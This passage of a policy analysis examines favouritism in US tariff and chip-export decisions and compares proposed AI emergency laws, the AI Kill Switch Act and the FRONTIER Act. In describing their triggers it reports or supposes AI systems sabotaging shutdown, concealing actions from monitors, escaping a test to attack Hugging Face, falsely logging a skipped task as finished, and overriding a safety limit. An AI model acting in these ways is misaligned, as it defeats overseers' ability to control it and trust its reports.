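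The stated criteria also mattered. Requests were 3.3 points less likely to succeed if the importer could buy a substitute outside China. On the criterion of strategic importance, the economists report that USTR virtually never approved products covered by "Made in China 2025", a Chinese industrial plan. This contradicts their own summary of the data, in which such products make up 62% of approved requests and only 35% of rejected ones. The discrepancy probably does not explain the result on donations, which changes little when they leave this criterion out.

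Companies that donate to Republicans may differ in other ways from those that donate to Democrats, so the economists tried leaving out solidly Republican states, comparing companies within the same state, leaving out the industries that give most to Republicans, and adjusting for the number of employees. The effects of donations remained, but the effect of lobbying often became too uncertain to rely on. Their claim that donations to influential senators counted for more is also shaky, because two of the four estimates for the two Senate committees they examined are indistinguishable from zero.

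Checks like these cannot rule out unmeasured differences, such as how well each company wrote its applications. The study also leaves out private conversations and donations to super PACs, which can accept unlimited sums. It covers only one administration, though the economists wrote in a summary for the Cato Institute that they were still obtaining data on the smaller number of exemptions handled under President Biden.

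The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) decided requests for tariff exclusions in a way that left plenty of room for favouritism. *U.S.-China Trade* (2021), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, found that USTR had refused 87% of about 53,000 requests. Officials told the auditors that no single factor was essential to a decision, so they could grant a request even when the product was available elsewhere. A test that loose lets an official justify either answer. The auditors read 16 case files, too few to generalise from, and found that USTR had handled multiple requests from the same company inconsistently. One file contained no explanation of the final decision. USTR wrote down its full procedures in February 2022, after it had made these decisions.

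### Steel and aluminium

The Commerce Department ran a separate exemption process for the steel and aluminium tariffs of 2018. It posted requests online and let American producers object, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Fotak and colleagues repeated their analysis on 14,671 of these requests and found that neither donations nor lobbying predicted the outcome, which they attribute to the stronger oversight. This is plausible, but the department also approved almost 89% of the requests in their sample, which left less room for favouritism.

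The process was still arbitrary in places. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General examined 115 exclusion requests that American producers had opposed for its report *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021). In 41% of them, officials recommended refusal even though the objecting producer had omitted required information or supplied it incompletely. In 58%, officials did not record how they decided that American supply was sufficient.

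One company said it had paid more than $40 million in tariffs on tinplate, the coated steel used for food cans, after officials accepted that an American producer could supply it. The producer had passed only the first stage of its quality trials. In another case, two of the department's experts advised approving a request for seamless pipe, but their superiors recommended refusing it and could not explain why.

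The Commerce Department complained that auditors from its Office of Inspector General had used old cases and picked some of them by hand. The office replied that the 100 randomly chosen cases looked slightly worse than the full set, with rates of 43% and 64%.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) describes more than 100 meetings and telephone calls between officials and interested companies, none with an official record of what was discussed. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, changed one of its review criteria within days of hearing from an objector. It also reconsidered several approvals at an objector's request, though the auditors had no evidence that it reversed any. They wrote of the "appearance" of improper influence and did not claim to have proved favouritism.

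These audits complicate the encouraging result on donations. Fotak and colleagues looked at donations from companies that asked for exemptions, so they would not have detected a favour to a steel producer that opposed an exemption. Such objections mattered a lot, since Commerce mostly refused requests that contained technical errors or that a domestic producer had opposed, according to GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs*.

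The inspector general could expose patterns in how the bureau handled steel requests because thousands of them were on file, along with the objections and replies. No comparable set of cases exists for the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

### Nvidia and AMD pay for access to China

In August 2025 Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of two chips to China, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. Both chips had needed export licences since April. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. Later that month, Nvidia said the government had not published any regulation setting out the payment.

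Trump defended the sales by calling the H20 chip "obsolete", and Lutnick said that selling China older chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the arrangement could become a model for other industries.

If the H20 would help the Chinese military, giving the Treasury 15% does not make it safer, and if it would not, there seems to be little reason for the restriction. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control statute forbids fees for handling licence applications. These prohibitions are an obstacle even if, as a defender could argue, the public deserves compensation for accepting a small risk, much as governments charge for pollution.

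None of this establishes favouritism. Nvidia and AMD compete directly and got the same rate, which counts against the idea that Trump was helping one at the other's expense. The deal is better evidence of arbitrariness, since he settled the price by haggling and published no standard for it. It also fits Heath's account of officials using a chokepoint to extract concessions. To find out whether access to the president mattered, an investigator would need to compare the deal with the treatment of a smaller chipmaker that sought a similar licence but whose chief executive could not visit the White House.

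In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. He said the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and others. In January 2026 the Commerce Department published conditions for such sales, including limits on chip performance and sales volume, and independent testing in the United States. A separate proclamation imposed a 25% tariff on certain imported advanced chips. The tariff would apply to chips made in Taiwan when they arrived for testing on their way to China.

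Officials said the terms would protect national security while supporting American jobs and technological leadership. Collecting the money at import rather than export looks like a way around the constitutional ban on export taxes, though that is an inference from the design. The H200 terms improve on the August deal in one respect, because competitors can read the conditions and complain if a rival escapes them. Commerce still judges each application separately, so favouritism remains possible.

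### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

The Emirati approvals raise a more serious suspicion, because money went to a business in which the president's family had a stake. Several events are on the record or come from detailed reporting:

- On 1 May 2025, World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, announced that the Emirati investment firm MGX would use its digital currency to make a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance.
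- Two weeks later, Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced plans for a huge AI campus there. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.
- In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips.
- In January 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million, four days before Trump's inauguration. Tahnoon is the Emirates' national security adviser and chairs both MGX and G42.

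The administration said the chip deals would tie the Gulf to American rather than Chinese technology, under security conditions and in return for Emirati investment in the United States. The White House denied any conflict of interest and said that Trump's children managed his business interests. Warmer relations with G42 also began before Trump returned to office. In 2024, the Biden administration supported Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the company.

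The New York Times investigated the Binance investment and the chip agreement in September 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other. But Trump's family stood to gain from good relations with the man who wanted the chips, which is a conflict of interest whether or not it changed the decision.

Saudi Arabia offers a partial comparison. On the day Commerce approved the chips for G42, it approved the same number for the Saudi company Humain, which suggests a policy towards the whole region. But Saudi Arabia also has business connections with the Trump family. A better comparison would be a country that posed similar security risks and wanted similar chips but had no such connections. It would also help to know what the security agencies advised before and after the Emirati investments, and whether political appointees overruled them.

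### Emergency powers in other countries

Supporters of broad discretion can accept some favouritism if strong executives save lives in a crisis. In *Emergencies*, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) tested part of that claim by comparing countries' constitutions. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and governments use them often. According to *This time is different?*, at least 137 countries declared a national emergency between 1985 and 2014.

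The Index of Emergency Powers, which that article describes, has two parts. One measures how hard it is to declare an emergency under a constitution, and the other measures how much power the executive gains by declaring one. A president who can act alone but gains few powers would score differently from one who needs parliament's approval but can then suspend basic rights.

Bjørnskov and Voigt found, to their surprise, that disasters of similar severity killed more people where the executive gains more power in an emergency. If stronger powers helped governments respond, fewer people should have died there. They also found that human rights suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

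That explanation accounts for the repression better than for the deaths, because a government can seize power and still run a competent rescue. Another possible explanation is that countries with weak administrations or violent histories tend to give their leaders more emergency power and also handle floods and earthquakes badly. The comparison adjusts for the severity of each disaster, but it cannot show what would have happened in the same country under a different constitution.

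Not all the results favour restraint. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that presidential democracies save more lives in natural disasters than parliamentary ones, which gives some support to Hamilton's argument for a single executive. In autocracies, political freedoms suffer badly after a disaster. The type of government may therefore matter as much as the wording of the emergency clause.

The findings apply to AI only loosely. The US Constitution has no general emergency clause, so American presidents rely on statutes that the index does not measure. Repression also differs from favouring one company over another. In a later chapter, *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) argue that researchers must separate emergencies over natural disasters from those over political turmoil. An AI emergency could resemble either. An attack on water plants would look much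 like a natural disaster, but an order against a company in a dispute with the government would already be political.

### Were Anthropic and OpenAI like cases?

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a better comparison for Fable 5 than GPT-5.6 is, because GPT-5.5 was already on the market. People usually compare the June 2026 order against Anthropic with the government's gentler handling of GPT-5.6 two weeks later, but OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6, and officials can delay a launch without taking anything away from customers.

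| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on 12 June 2026 | Public | Public | Unreleased |
| Public evidence of the reported jailbreak | Amazon's findings, known only at second hand | R Street's claim that it also worked here | None |
| Government action | Order backed by penalties | None known | Request for a limited first release |
| Effect on customers | Offline for 18 days | None | Wider access delayed, apparently by a few weeks at most |

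The companies also differed politically. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's contract terms and in February 2026 gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Trump's main super PAC in 2025, according to federal election filings. The tariff study would not have counted a donation of that kind.

These facts fit favouritism, but with only two companies to compare, almost any explanation will fit. Anthropic differed from OpenAI in its politics, but also in the warning officials had received and in how readily it reportedly cooperated. Two companies are too few to separate these influences statistically, as can be done with 7,015 applications. A later episode also counts against a simple vendetta. AI agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during 2026, and there is no public record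 of an export order against either company over the break-ins.

The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic comes closer to meeting the test because the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. However, the two courts disagreed about the motive.

For the June order, a few missing documents could settle much of the argument:

- **Tests on GPT-5.5 from before 12 June.** If Amazon's technique failed on GPT-5.5, a difference in risk could explain the different treatment, but not if it worked equally well. If nobody tried it, the department skipped the most obvious comparison.
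- **Evidence that a China-linked group had reached Mythos.** This could justify stricter treatment of Mythos 5, although it would not by itself explain the restriction on Fable 5.
- **The first requests to each company.** A refusal by Anthropic would say much less about the company if it had only a couple of hours to decide while OpenAI had weeks to negotiate.
- **Officials' messages about the decision.** As in the census case, emails could expose a pretext if officials discussed the Pentagon dispute or Anthropic's politics. Messages concerned only with the jailbreak would support the government's account.

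## Whether a trigger for an AI emergency can be written in advance

Comparing how officials treated two AI companies would be easier if a statute had defined in advance what counts as an emergency, but the wording is hard to get right. A precise trigger misses dangers nobody foresaw. For example, a law that lets officials shut down a model once it has killed ten people would not let them act against one that has copied itself onto thousands of hospital computers and is still dormant. A law covering any "serious threat from AI" would reach that model, but it would also reach any other model that an official dislikes and can describe as a threat, which restores the discretion the trigger was supposed to limit.

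Members of the House introduced two bills on 23 July 2026 that differ on when an official can act. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the official to wait until something has happened, while the FRONTIER Act allows him to act on a forecast.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at cloud prices. It applies to a company that offers such a system to others and that, counting its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, must update both definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year. He must consider the burden on small businesses, among other listed factors, and anything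 else he finds relevant. The executive would therefore have considerable say over which companies it can shut down.

The Secretary can issue an order once he determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event qualify if they happen outside red-teaming "or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
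- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

An official can get around the strict-looking numbers because loss of control requires no harm. If a manager tells an AI assistant to book the cheapest flight to Denver, and it signs her up for an airline credit card to get the discount, it has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended.

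The main limit is therefore on the response, which must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary can order the company to stop the model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. He must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. The company has to preserve the model's weights and its operating data, which would help a later investigator judge whether the order was justified.

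The bill sets no expiry date for an order. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force while he does, and the request fails if he has not replied within five days. The company also has 60 days from the order to petition the D.C. Circuit. The bill gives the court no deadline and no standard of review. Judges would presumably apply the usual test for arbitrary action, since the bill does not remove it, and that alone would be an improvement on export law. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require him to publish his reasons. A company that defies an order risks a penalty of up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company within the bill's scope, one day's maximum penalty equals about two weeks of covered revenue.

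### Four cases

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the June export order. The text only partly supports this claim for the attack and barely supports it for the order.

The Hugging Face attack began during one of OpenAI's own tests, so the bill's exclusion for testing may protect the company, a problem Broadband Breakfast raises. OpenAI could argue that the agents were still taking its test. The Secretary could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left. The Secretary's reading makes more sense, because otherwise a company could exempt an escaped agent by calling the escape part of the test. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

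The revenue test causes more trouble. Lieu's office names GPT-5.6 Sol as the model that escaped, while Broadband Breakfast relays a report that OpenAI had not released the model involved. Neither model could have earned anything in 2025. If the $500 million must come from the model itself, the bill would not cover a new model until the year after its release, when it may already be out of date. To cover it sooner, the Secretary would have to count everything a company earns from models of that size, or rewrite the definition.

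Even on the readings that favour him, he could not have used the power during the attack, because he would not have known whose agents were carrying it out. Afterwards he could have ordered the company to stop running similar tests. If he had used the attack as an excuse to shut down ChatGPT, the company could have challenged the order as disproportionate.

The power probably would not cover the flaw in Fable 5 that led to the June order. A jailbroken model does what its user asks. Amazon's researchers had found the flaw by testing, and nobody had reported deaths or damage from it. A Secretary determined to use the power could argue that a model writing attack code is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but then almost every jailbreak would count as a loss of control.

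Some of the bill's supporters seem to think it goes further. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in the sponsors' announcement that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the words "credible risk" only in the part about what shutdown equipment companies should maintain. The government could issue an order only after an incident has occurred. That requirement would prevent misuse of the new power in a case like this one, but the bill doesn't change export law, so Lutnick could still have sent Anthropic the same letter.

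Suppose a model controls the chemicals at a town's waterworks. One night it schedules a dangerous dose of chlorine, and an engineer cancels the command ten minutes before it runs. If the logs show that the model ignored a safety limit to meet a cost target it had set itself, the incident counts as a loss of control and the Secretary can act that night. If the model was pursuing the town's goal but misread a sensor, the Secretary might have to wait for ten deaths before acting, even if two hundred other towns use the same model.

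He could point out that the bill mentions behaviour "contrary to the instruction" of the operator where critical infrastructure is involved. But the bill gives this as an example of pursuing an unintended goal, and a misread sensor is only a mistake. Experts might need weeks to establish which of these happened, though the harm to people drinking the water is the same either way. Misuse seems less likely here because the town has its own records. An order that stopped waterworks from using the model would also be easy to defend, but one that cut off every law firm and school would not.

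Suppose the founder of an AI company calls the president a coward on television. A week later the company reports, as the bill requires, that its model skipped a task and marked it as finished in a monitoring log. Because the model concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism, the Secretary can use the emergency power. The Secretary shuts the model down, although rival companies have reported forty similar incidents and received no orders.

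A covered incident did occur, so checking for one would not expose the Secretary's misuse of the power. The two officials he consulted work for the same president. The company's best argument is that a shutdown is far out of proportion to one false log entry, and it can also claim retaliation, but its model stays offline unless the court suspends the order. The company may not know about the forty other incidents, because the bill exempts companies' reports from freedom-of-information laws. The Secretary could also choose a less visible punishment by ordering the suspension of accounts that he identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service, and one of those accounts might belong to a newspaper.

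A short addition to the bill would make this much harder. Congress could require the Secretary to review similar reports from other companies within, say, ten days of an order and to explain any difference in treatment to a judge. This requirement would not delay the order.

### The FRONTIER Act and the European Union's rules

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give its emergency power to the Commerce Secretary, the official who sent the June letter. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it. The power covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whatever its revenue. (The sponsors' copy prints the figure as 10 times 26, which is 260.)

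The Secretary must find a present or impending catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model escaping control, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or help with a weapon that is not publicly available.

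Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the European Union's executive, has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the company if it refuses.

| | FRONTIER Act | EU Artificial Intelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for a restriction | An imminent catastrophic risk | That the restriction is "necessary and appropriate" |
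| Steps beforehand | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time | The Commission can demand documents, test the model and hold talks with the company |
| Right to be heard | A hearing on request, with a decision within 30 days | At least ten working days to respond first, or a hearing afterwards if the case is urgent |
| Length | Up to 45 days at first, then up to 90 days at a time | No fixed limit |
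| Maximum penalty | $10 million a day, and ten years in prison for wilful violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A billion-dollar threshold would rest on a forecast, even though it sounds as exact as a threshold of ten deaths. The FRONTIER Act relies more on procedure. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary view of the danger, but to keep the model offline for longer, he needs a final order with a written finding that sets out his facts and reasons. He can't repeat a provisional order on the same facts. At the hearing, he must show the company the information he relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. This seems a sensible way to ease the dilemma, because a loose trigger does less harm when it supports only a short order. However, he can renew a final order as often as he likes with fresh findings. Congress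 gets a copy within three days but, unlike in Ackerman's scheme, it doesn't get a vote.

This bill would apply differently to the four cases. The power covers a company's internal use of a model and has no exclusion for testing, so it could apply to the agents that attacked Hugging Face if the Secretary found a risk of damage on the required scale. Even so, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, asked in August for new wording on containment because of the attack, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

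For the June flaw, much would depend on Anthropic's evidence that other models could do the same things, and the bill's wording could support either side. Its definition covers help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic if anyone could get the same help from GPT-5.4. But the Secretary could point to a separate exclusion for public information, which counts only sources "other than a foundation model". The Secretary would also have to explain how minor, already known vulnerabilities could cause a billion dollars of damage. The broken sensor at the waterworks probably falls outside the bill, even if it could poison a whole town, because a malfunction is not a weapon, a cyberattack, a crime or an escape.

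The false log entry would fall far short of qualifying, which protects the critic better than the AI Kill Switch Act does. But a Secretary willing to exaggerate could still issue a provisional order, which he does not have to publish. Until he issued a final order, courts could review the provisional one only on a claim that the emergency section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A complaint that he acted out of spite does not clearly fit that exception, though judges might hear it anyway because they are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims. If they did not, he could keep the critic's model offline for 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June shutdown, then let the order lapse without ever facing a judge. Congress should probably let courts review provisional orders from the first day, even if it tells them to leave an order in force unless the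 company has a strong case.

The bill's technical safeguard is also easy to avoid. The Secretary must apply his published methods for assessing a risk before he makes a final finding, but only if he has published any.

The FRONTIER Act would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use older statutes for that purpose, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not prevent. An official might instead cite another ground, such as access by foreign spies, which was part of Lutnick's argument in June. The bill partly addresses this by covering actions that rest "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a company could use officials' remarks about a jailbreak as evidence of their real concern.

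The EU statute is looser about grounds. The Commission can demand safety measures if its own evaluation of a model raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which roughly means a large-scale danger to health, safety, rights or society. For a recall, the harshest measure, the same article states only that it must be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably want an evaluation first, since it has to give exact grounds and may have to defend them in court. During talks, it can accept a company's promises and make them binding by formal decision. There was no such procedure for Anthropic's promises to Lutnick. The EU rules seem better suited to a danger that builds up over months than to an attack in progress. They also generally don't cover testing before a model reaches the market, so an attack like the one in July would raise the same difficulty for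 the Commission.

### Where the bills stand

If the current Congress does not pass the two bills before it ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act, now in the House Homeland Security Committee, passed before then. He will have more influence in January, when he becomes chairman of the House Democratic caucus. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also supports requiring a kill switch and said in October that he hoped to "get something done" before January, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

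LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in Guthrie's committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would keep stricter state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. She released an outline on 19 November but had not released bill text a week later. The reported changes don't address the gap in court review, so it may remain.

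Some senators object to any government control over shutting down AI. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). He would leave it with the companies. That would remove the danger of a vindictive shutdown by the government, and a company usually understands its own model best. But a company loses sales if it switches its model off, and it may fail to notice a problem, as OpenAI did during the Hugging Face attack.

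### Governors and their disaster laws

State governors may already have the power to declare an AI emergency. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, points out that many state emergency statutes cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Legislators wrote them with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but an AI incident could qualify. Once a governor declares an emergency, many of these statutes let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Frazier worries that fear of AI will make such declarations normal before any emergency occurs. He cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity.

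A Vermont governor would struggle to make a San Francisco company switch off a model nationwide. California's governor is better placed because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the state, and its emergency law lists cyberterrorism as a possible cause of an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would not clearly stop him, since its emergency section binds only federal officials and the bill preserves general state laws that do not target AI developers. A company could therefore win protection from the Commerce Secretary and still receive an order from California's governor.

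Some states limited these powers during the pandemic, but only after governors had used them. In 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely. It held that the legislature had given the governor too much of its power with too little guidance. The US Supreme Court has not accepted this kind of argument since 1935. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that an emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. They also let the legislature end an emergency by simple majority without the governor's signature, the kind of power Congress lost in *Chadha*.

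Frazier wants states to set four limits before an AI emergency arrives:

- **An objective trigger.** A governor would need verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a laboratory's unchecked warning would not be enough.
- **Approval by the legislature.** A declaration would lapse unless legislators ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days.
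- **A fixed duration.** Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.
- **A list of permitted tools.** The law would state which powers apply to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

The list of tools may be the most useful, because it limits the damage even when the trigger is badly drafted. A governor who wrongly declares an emergency can do much less harm if the law allows him only to disconnect a model from hospitals and power stations. The time limits would help a company only in a long dispute, since 14 days without customers is most of what Anthropic suffered in June.

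Frazier would require a finding from a technical body independent of the company before a governor could act. The body must also be independent of the governor, because a governor with a grudge could fill it with his own supporters. Frazier says that none of his limits would stop a governor from acting in the first hours of a real crisis, but waiting for the finding could delay him, since few states have engineers who could test a frontier model overnight. A state could instead let the governor act at once on his own written reasons and cancel the order automatically if the technical body has not confirmed the danger within three days.
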